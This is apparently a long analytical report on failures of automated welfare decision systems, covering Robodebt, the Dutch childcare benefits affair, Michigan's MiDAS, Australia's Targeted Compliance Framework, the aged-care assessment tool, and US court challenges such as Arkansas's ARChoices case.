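Their tax records are identical, so no calculation based on the annual total can tell them apart. Somebody has to find out when the money came in, for instance from payslips. The manual reviews had done this, at least in the files that officers chose.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking then that the government couldn't possibly have done it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.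 By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through its online system.

The department knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, pointed out that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing to two ministers said that the plan would need new legislation. The Royal Commission found that by early March the proposal for Cabinet claimed that no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. This fits the prediction closely, because most of the false debts that followed came from one decision about data, which a few people pushed through within weeks despite the lawyers' advice.

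### How the burden of proof moved to the claimant

Before Robodebt, officials had to gather evidence of a suspected overpayment, but Robodebt required recipients to produce evidence against it, for periods up to five years in the past. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

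Failing to respond counted against recipients, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department wrote to whatever address it had on file, even for people who had left the benefit system years earlier. Others logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

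In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. The Dutch traffic fines agency's notices also had no telephone number at first, but in Australia the Royal Commission established that the omission was deliberate and that the projected savings depended on keeping people away from staff.

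Debt recovery could be abrupt. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the government took 11,500 dollars from her bank account in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that this was six months' wages. She could no longer afford medical care for her daughter.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts on appeal because an average alone could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other people's income. It could have tested the method by appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, but did not. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so later claimants had no way of knowing that others had won on the same point.

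In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The department also avoided a ruling in court. When a recipient, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. In a second case, Amato, the court declared in November 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

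The Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier investigation of Robodebt, in 2017, had made matters worse. The Department of Social Services gave him new legal advice that supported averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for the older advice, officials gave an explanation for the contradiction that the Royal Commission found to be untrue. His report concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited it for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The investigation had the form of accountability that Bovens describes, but the Ombudsman depended on the departments for his facts, and his favourable report then protected them from other critics.

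### Who answered for Robodebt, and what the government repaid

In 2020 the government promised to refund debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging. It reimbursed 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The refunds did not compensate people for the harm the debts had caused. Some recipients had gone hungry, and some had died by suicide.

Compensation came much later, starting with a class action settlement of 112 million dollars that predated the Royal Commission's evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further 548.5 million in June 2026, of which 475 million goes to about 125,000 people. That is an average of 3,800 dollars each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion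 dollars, whereas the budget package that launched it was supposed to save 1.7 billion over five years.

As of September 2026, the compensation payments were due before the end of the year (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). That month Parliament passed a law to stop the payments from reducing people's other benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

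Holding individuals responsible proved harder than returning money. The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 public servants and announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each led the Department of Human Services. Among other things, it found that Campbell had let averaging resume in August 2017 when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be wrong. Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Both had left the service, so the Commission could not penalise them. For five years they must disclose the findings, if asked, when they apply to rejoin the service. The Commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four officials still in their jobs, but one of them retired before being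 penalised.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. They were Campbell, four other senior officials and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as defined by its governing law, and cleared the other four. Canberra Daily reports that it attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

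Neither finding will lead to a criminal charge. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that there was too little admissible evidence, since key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal court. The kind of hearing that is best at getting people to talk may therefore produce nothing a prosecutor can use, which makes it hard to get both the facts and a punishment. The results for Campbell differed because two bodies asked different questions. One cleared her of acting corruptly, while another examined whether she had done her job with care and found 12 breaches.

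Elish feared that the nearest employee would take the blame for an automated system. In these investigations the blame went to people near the top, and the Australian Public Service Commission acknowledged that nobody had listened when frontline staff raised concerns. De Somerville nevertheless called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". This resembles the retribution gap that Danaher predicted, but the machine did not cause it, since people designed the rule and lawyers warned them about it. The obstacles to punishment were the law of evidence and the fact that several of those responsible had already resigned or retired. This supports Schmitz and Bryson's claim that institutions create such gaps for themselves.

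### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a predictive score helped select people to face an exceptionally harsh rule. The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance based on an estimate and settles the correct amount later. For years it read the law as all or nothing. For example, a family's childcare might cost 12,000 euros, of which the state paid 10,000 and the parents owed 2,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only 1,800, the authority could demand the whole 10,000 back.

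From 2013, a risk model trained on past cases scored applications before officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how a foreign nationality raised the score and officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a file. The Dutch data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it 2.75 million euros.

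The algorithm was only partly to blame for the affair, although popular accounts often blame it entirely. Fraud teams also pursued entire groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however the authority had found them. Officials could also label a parent grossly negligent and then refuse her an ordinary repayment plan. The model mattered because it directed this treatment disproportionately at people with foreign nationality, and because nobody handling a case could say what had started it.

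Contesting a decision helped Dutch parents even less than it helped Australians. Australians who reached the tribunal had a fair chance of winning, but Dutch parents could lose even at the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families caught up in one fraud investigation and called for compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

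A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It held ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts and parliament itself responsible. Parliament had passed the law and demanded toughness on fraud. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

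By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least 30,000 euros. These figures count applicants and those who qualified, so they don't give an error rate for the risk model or for childcare benefit decisions in general.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case.

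Court records from later lawsuits describe a calculation much like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in the first half and claimed benefits in the second seemed to have hidden wages. Michigan's penalty was far heavier than Australia's. The state demanded repayment of the benefit plus four times that amount, so a supposed overpayment of 1,000 dollars became a debt of 5,000 dollars before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

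The evidence on Michigan comes from the state's auditor general, lawsuits and a review the agency carried out after a federal case, as the state never held anything like a royal commission. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software alone made 40,195 findings of fraud, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

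The second figure is just as important for the argument about human oversight, because nearly half of the findings were still wrong when a person had taken part. The error rate may be lower in these cases because officials caught many of the machine's mistakes, or only because they received different and easier cases. The review did not assign cases at random, so it can't show which explanation is right.

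The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The refunds did little for people who had already gone bankrupt or lost a home. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to a fair procedure, and the state settled for $20 million.

### A law that changed while the software did not

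While the Robodebt Royal Commission was still hearing witnesses, another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling benefits unlawfully. The framework penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments or job applications. After repeated failures they enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third ends the payment. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

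Until April 2022, the law said the responsible official "must" impose the penalty on a job seeker in this zone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to decide both whether the person had an excuse and whether cancelling the payment was a sensible response. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose her income.

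The software stayed the same. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official considered whether the person had an excuse and recorded that there was none, and the computer then immediately cancelled the payment without anyone considering the new question. This happened to 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused such cancellations in July 2024, and to another 45 afterwards under a related provision. Even a full payment leaves a single job seeker below one common estimate of the Australian poverty line.

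A person took part in each of these decisions, so a rule requiring only human involvement would not have prevented the error. The law already treated the computer's decisions as those of the department's most senior official, but this did not lead anyone to exercise the discretion Parliament had created.

The department's explanation to the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes an unusually clear case of the problem of many hands. The department's policy team believed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers believed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Both thought the amendment would only describe existing practice, so nobody changed the procedures or the program. Quality checks missed the problem because they compared the software with the department's own procedures, which contained the same error.

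The same 2022 law required the department to adopt protections for people who used its digital services, covering matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the department had drafted the protections but not adopted them. After the Robodebt report, it had decided to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions, which was also a response to Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted the wish for consistency but pointed out that the department could have adopted the protections and revised them later.

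The problems probably go beyond one missing step. In 2020, the department's technical staff had already found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. In a June 2025 review, the consultancy Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not vouch for its decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, found that the plan for putting things right was neither fair nor reasonable, and that the department poorly supervised the private companies that manage most job seekers. According to the Antipoverty Centre's *Vague and incoherent*, the report described the information that affected people had received as "vague" and "incoherent". The centre is an advocacy group and a fierce critic of the framework, but its complaint echoes Robodebt, where people also had to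 work out from baffling letters what the government had done to them.

The sums are small compared with Robodebt's. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported that the department had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The government also set aside $44 million, most of it for officials who will consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. They can restore this missing step if they have time to do more than confirm the system's proposed decision.

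Cancellations are also the rarest penalty. The charity federation ACOSS (2025) counted one million payment suspensions in a single year. The 964 cases are therefore a firm minimum for one legal error and provide little evidence of how many of the framework's other decisions were wrong.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries follow disasters, and four disasters cannot show how often automated systems fail because nobody knows how many comparable systems governments run. Four failures would be an alarming 10% of 40 systems, but only 0.1% of 4,000. The disputes over Australia's aged-care assessment tool, Arkansas's cuts to home care and a South African grant are further cases, but they do not show how many systems exist. The largely automated Dutch child benefit system, by contrast, has caused no comparable scandal.

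This selection also weakens the support for the prediction about general choices. In all four systems, investigators could trace much of the harm to a few decisions about rules or data. But a single bad rule harms thousands of people in the same way, which attracts newspapers and parliaments. If a thousand caseworkers each made a few careless mistakes a month, the total harm might be as great, but it would probably not lead to a royal commission. Inquiries are therefore much better suited to finding the failures that the theory of system-level bureaucracy describes than to finding scattered mistakes by individual caseworkers.

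The inquiries also rarely compare the machine with an unaided official, although Young and colleagues recommended doing so. Before Robodebt, officials carried out 20,000 manual reviews a year, and nobody seems to have measured how many reached the wrong answer. Robodebt was unlawful and inaccurate, but without that figure we cannot tell how much less accurate it was than the process it replaced.

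The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easily people can use the system. That body could randomly sample decisions from systems that nobody has complained about and work out how many were wrong.

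## The Australian aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

Unlike Robodebt, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is still in use, and officials, clinicians and politicians are arguing over whether it does harm.

The tool is part of Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for services to help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and records the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, as it has since 1 November 2025. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the assessor cannot change that level even when she believes, in her clinical judgement, that it is wrong.

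Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, insists the IAT is not artificial intelligence. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* likewise describes it as a rules-based algorithm. But critics of the tool mostly object that nobody they meet can change its answer, and they could object to a paper form with a fixed scoring key for the same reason.

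### How answers become a funding level and a place in the queue

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefing papers that officials had to release under freedom of information law, gives the best description of the algorithm. The calculation has three layers. The algorithm first groups people by what they can do for themselves. It then accounts for how far their needs are already being met, and finally for any *compounding factors*, which make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

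Suppose two widowers both need help to shower, and so start in the same group. If one has a daughter who already comes every morning to help him, the second layer can separate them. If the other man also has a condition that complicates his care, the third layer can move them further apart.

The third layer consists of regression equations, which in their simplest form look like *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* represents a fact about the person and each *b* is a weight that statisticians have estimated from past cases. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which define the funding levels in law, spell out the first two layers but not these equations. When the tool went live, a claimant could therefore work out only part of her result from the law.

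The formula is based on human judgement. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts scored how much support someone would need, given their answers. It also objects that the IAT includes 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound. This is only partly right, because independent errors tend to offset each other. If 11 scores each have a typical error of one point, their sum has a typical error of about √11, or 3.3 points, rather than 11. But the errors may not be independent. A proud man who tells the assessor that he manages well will score too low on several questionnaires. Near the boundary between two funding levels, even a small error can put someone in the lower one.

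A separate algorithm sets each person's priority, which affects how long they wait. SBS reported the case of John Wilson, who was almost 92. He qualified for Level 7, the second-highest level, worth 58,000 dollars a year, which was more than his family had expected. But the algorithm gave him a low priority, and the family learned he would have to wait ten months. A relative named Meehan wrote several letters to the minister. She said she'd had no idea that "it all got fed into a machine".

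### How assessors lost the override

The department tested the IAT's questions in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It then asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its reviewers thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before letting it affect funding, and they excluded from their scope whether the system could replace a human decision-maker.

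They also found that assessors used the incontinence and depression questionnaires with fewer than 3% of the 22,002 participants, or at most about 660 people each, probably because few others met the criteria. Assessors made very little use of the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate hearing learned that the decision to remove the override was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet the department had told assessors in early guidance that they could override the algorithm, the aged-care news site HelloCare (2026) noted, citing the ABC. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who was in the group that worked on the tool's design, felt that the finished system betrayed the group's intentions, HelloCare (2026) reported.

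Two weeks before the launch, officials were still working out what the assessors' manual should allow. In emails from October 2025, they discussed example scenarios from the team that reviews decisions, and one official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". Once the Rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level, the *assessment delegate*, who formally makes the decision, has no legal authority to choose a different level.

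The new manual came out on 31 October, the day before the tool took effect. It let assessors depart from the result only to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the level the algorithm produced. The software kept its override function even though the law no longer allowed that discretion. The Targeted Compliance Framework had the opposite problem, because its software had not been updated to reflect a law that gave officials more discretion. An assessor who used the aged-care override would have to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations that carry out assessments, as part of managing their contracts.

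In talking points for that week's calls to assessment organisations, the department said the manual had "clarified" when staff could override the algorithm. But the prepared questions and answers in the same document include the line "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", followed by a question about how anyone would know the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it. Officials therefore understood that assessors were losing discretion, and they expected the objection that critics later made.

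There is much less evidence about what the minister knew. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says that released emails show the department warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the tool, but a petition is a weak source for such a claim. The department blacked out much of the October correspondence, and what remains shows only what officials knew. Rae certainly knew of the complaint by 9 February 2026. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked him in Parliament that day whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". In March he was still saying it was a "misunderstanding" that anyone had removed an override.

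### The case for applying one rule to everyone

Rae gave his clearest defence in June, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said an assessment has a subjective part, in which a person finds out what the claimant needs, and an objective part, in which the system applies the rules. "The rules have to be the same for everyone", he said. The department adds that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently.

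This is a serious argument, and it resembles the case that Young and colleagues make for artificial discretion. Before a tool like this, two people with the same needs could get different amounts of funding because one had a more generous assessor. Allowing overrides could bring that inconsistency back. Overrides would probably also raise funding more often than they lowered it, since an assessor sitting in someone's living room has much more reason to move them up a level than down. If the budget is fixed, each increase leaves less for people still waiting.

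This argument is weakened, however, by the fact that assessors' judgement still affects the result through the answers they record. An assessor who thinks the level is too low may be tempted to describe the person as a little frailer, much as officials in other automated agencies have adjusted what they enter. An auditor can find an override with a written reason far more easily than a slightly exaggerated answer. Banning overrides may therefore make some inconsistency harder to detect without removing it.

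A standard formula also does worst with people whose circumstances its designers did not foresee. Liao reports that the IAT repeatedly rated cases of motor neurone disease as less urgent than they were, even though the patients were deteriorating rapidly. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, called this a confession rather than a reform. The episode fits the prediction that people with unusual circumstances fare worst where no official can override the result. The correction came only after the first patients had suffered from the error, as Alkhatib and Bernstein would expect.

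A new rule for one disease doesn't help people with other conditions. The person who started the petition has a partner with a brain tumour, who was on Level 3 of four under the old system. After reassessment, the algorithm put the partner on Level 3 of eight, which the petition describes as a fraction of the previous support. The couple can no longer afford the physiotherapy that helps the partner keep walking. This is one family's account and doesn't establish what the right level would have been, but the assessor could not have changed the result even if it was wrong.

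### What the Ombudsman found, and what he did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes it in detail.

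He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the department's public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers produced a result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms. The other concerned the proposed auditing body.

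The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had discussed the same royal commission recommendation by email and concluded that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions can be right, because a statistician could easily follow the regression equations if she had them, but the department had not published them. The official noted that the department treated its algorithm for funding residential care in the same way, so withholding the equations seems to have been an established practice.

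On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department released information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results. Recalculation is a sensible standard, because an adviser who can reproduce a claimant's result can also find which answer changed it.

The department defended itself by citing 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others, completed in 2024–25, that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This explains how the department can point to a large trial while Liao reports evidence to a Senate committee that the algorithm was never trialled before it was rolled out. The department trialled the questions in 2023, but not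 the final algorithm with its results binding on everyone.

The Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results against people's clinical needs, so he could not say how common wrong funding levels were. His report shows that the department ran the system unfairly, but the IAT could be more accurate than the assessors it constrains, or much less accurate.

Nobody else seems to have settled this. In June, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, senators heard that an outside organisation had examined the data behind the algorithm but that no independent professional had audited its results. Senator David Pocock complained that the department had never compared the algorithm's conclusions with those of clinicians who had assessed people independently. Such a study would be fairly simple. Two clinicians would each assess the same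 few hundred people without seeing the IAT's result. If the algorithm disagreed with the clinicians no more often than they disagreed with each other, the department's case would be much stronger. If it regularly gave lower results than both clinicians, as Open Forum suspects it might, there would be a very strong case for an override. Because the study would treat clinicians' opinions as the standard, it would also help to follow people for a year and see who ended up in hospital.

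### What the review figures can show

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Like the mandatory reconsideration Ruth went through in England, this is an internal review by the department responsible for the tool, not an appeal to a tribunal.

Liao gives the fullest figures. Between 1 November 2025 and early June 2026, the department received 989 requests and finalised 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes total 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained. The success rate depends heavily on which requests one counts.

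| Requests counted | Number | Share in which the decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed, varied or set aside | 224 | 59% |
| All with a reported outcome | 541 | 24% |
| All finalised | 606 | 22% |
| All received, including those still open | 989 | 13% |

The 59% figure is the most useful for someone deciding whether to persist with a valid complaint. It is close to the share of claimants who win at a British social security tribunal. The 22% or 24% figure is a fairer measure of whether the process helps the people who turn to it, though some of those who withdrew may have got what they wanted another way. None of these figures is an error rate for the IAT.

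In all of 2024–25, under the old assessment system, there were only 170 requests. The monthly average has since risen about tenfold, from 14 to 140. Liao's figure of nearly sixfold compares seven months with twelve. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or early problems with a new programme rather than worse decisions. If assessors kept up the pace of 2024–25, still fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. Frail people may not have the energy to ask, and some, like Meehan, did not know that an algorithm was involved. People who received too much money had no reason to complain, so those errors don't show up in the figures.

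A successful review also doesn't mean that a person overruled the formula. The department reads the Rules as permitting only the level the algorithm produces, so a reviewer bound by the same Rules can presumably change a level only if the recorded answers were wrong or incomplete. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, a claimant can contest the facts *x* that go into the calculation, but she has no way to show that the formula gives the wrong answer for her even when every fact is correct. Robodebt's victims could argue that averaging broke the law, but that argument isn't available here because the law prescribes the calculation.

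### Parliament and the review route due in January 2027

By mid-2026 the dispute had crossed party lines. Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. In June, Ruston introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) described the bill as potentially one of the more consequential reversals of the government's aged-care reforms.

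The government responded with an escalation process for complex cases. Brown reports that humans would be able to overrule the tool. Liao describes a much narrower process, in which assessors can correct the information they enter but the algorithm still determines the funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the process "a sensible approach" but wanted several details clarified, including how someone could appeal.

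In October the Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if the tool's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process.

The Senate Community Affairs References Committee began its inquiry, *Support at Home Program* (2025), three days after the tool took effect, and was due to report on 24 November 2026. Its interim report recommends that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people must pay towards their services, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wants the law changed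 immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for pushing people into hospital or residential care too early.

The IAT is probably only part of the reason for those admissions. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool alongside long waits for assessments and services, the structure of co-payments, rising prices and too much reliance on hardship applications. An override would do little for someone who has the right funding level but can't afford the co-payment. Yesil Science also points out that an override would not fix whatever in the software misclassified people.

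The status of Ruston's bill is unclear. Liao describes it as still before the Senate, but according to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. It had evidently not become law by late November, when the committee was still asking for legislation.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances, apparently the escalation process under another name, to begin in January 2027. Its value will depend on whether officials can only correct the answers and rerun the calculation or can set a different funding level themselves. Studies of human reviewers can help to show whether officials would use that power well. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the IAT sets funding levels and priorities, and its report should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

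## Appeals and court cases against automated decisions

Older Australians cannot contest the aged-care formula, because the law prescribes it. In the United States, Europe and South Africa, people have gone to court over an automated system's rules or the secrecy around them. Judges in these cases mostly asked what the institution had told the people affected and whether anyone who could change the result would listen to them. They rarely considered whether a machine should decide at all.

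### The American right to notice and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare. New York City had been stopping people's payments before giving them a full hearing. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone who lives on welfare may have nothing to eat while waiting. The city also had to tell recipients its reasons in advance and let them speak in person and question hostile witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to pay for one.

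In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) the Court made the test more flexible. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. The Court ruled that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefit was stopped. It thought that the benefit depended less on financial need than welfare did, and that officials could judge medical reports on paper.

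The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software undermines these protections. If a program does not record which rules it applied, the agency cannot explain its reasons in a letter. She also described how programmers in Colorado put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. American agencies normally have to publish a new rule and invite comments before adopting it, so the programmers had in effect changed policy without the required procedure. Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail for each case, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also saw a weakness in the Mathews test, because paying an expert to examine software seems too expensive when only one person's benefit is at stake, even though the examination could correct thousands of decisions.

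### What claimants won in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for carers to help disabled people at home. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018). Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person received. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers about their needs, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Most people could then get no more than a set number of hours, under 40 a week.

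Almost half of the people on the programme had their care cut, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). One was Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and reach the bathroom. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that her hours fell from 56 a week to 32. Friedland points out in *What Happens to Democracy When AI Makes the Decisions?* that her condition had not improved. Lecher also reported that the lawsuits had exposed errors in the software. The contractor had used a version that took no account of diabetes problems and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, and the coding error mostly lowered people's hours.

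Claimants sued in federal and state court. In November 2016 the federal judge ruled that the department's letters were inadequate and ordered it to explain in plain terms why it was reducing a person's care, with specific references to the method and to that person's health. The state case challenged the algorithm itself. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) reports that its seven clients had lost an average of 43% of their care, and that some had gone without meals or sat in their own waste. These clients had especially strong cases, so the figure does not represent the typical cut.

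In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven and ruled that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted it properly, because it had not given the public adequate notice in 2016. His reasoning was close to Citron's argument about rules that agencies adopt without public comment. The department could still adopt the same algorithm if it followed the proper procedure, and NWA Online's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reports that a legislative subcommittee cleared the way for this three days later. The department issued an emergency rule, which Griffen also blocked. He held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that finding in 2019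 because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

The claimants could not simply return to having nurses decide their care, because even if judges stopped one formula, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid effectively required another. Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the agency wrote to the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account, *Court Ordered Information*, says that federal approval for ARChoices had depended on using an objective tool.

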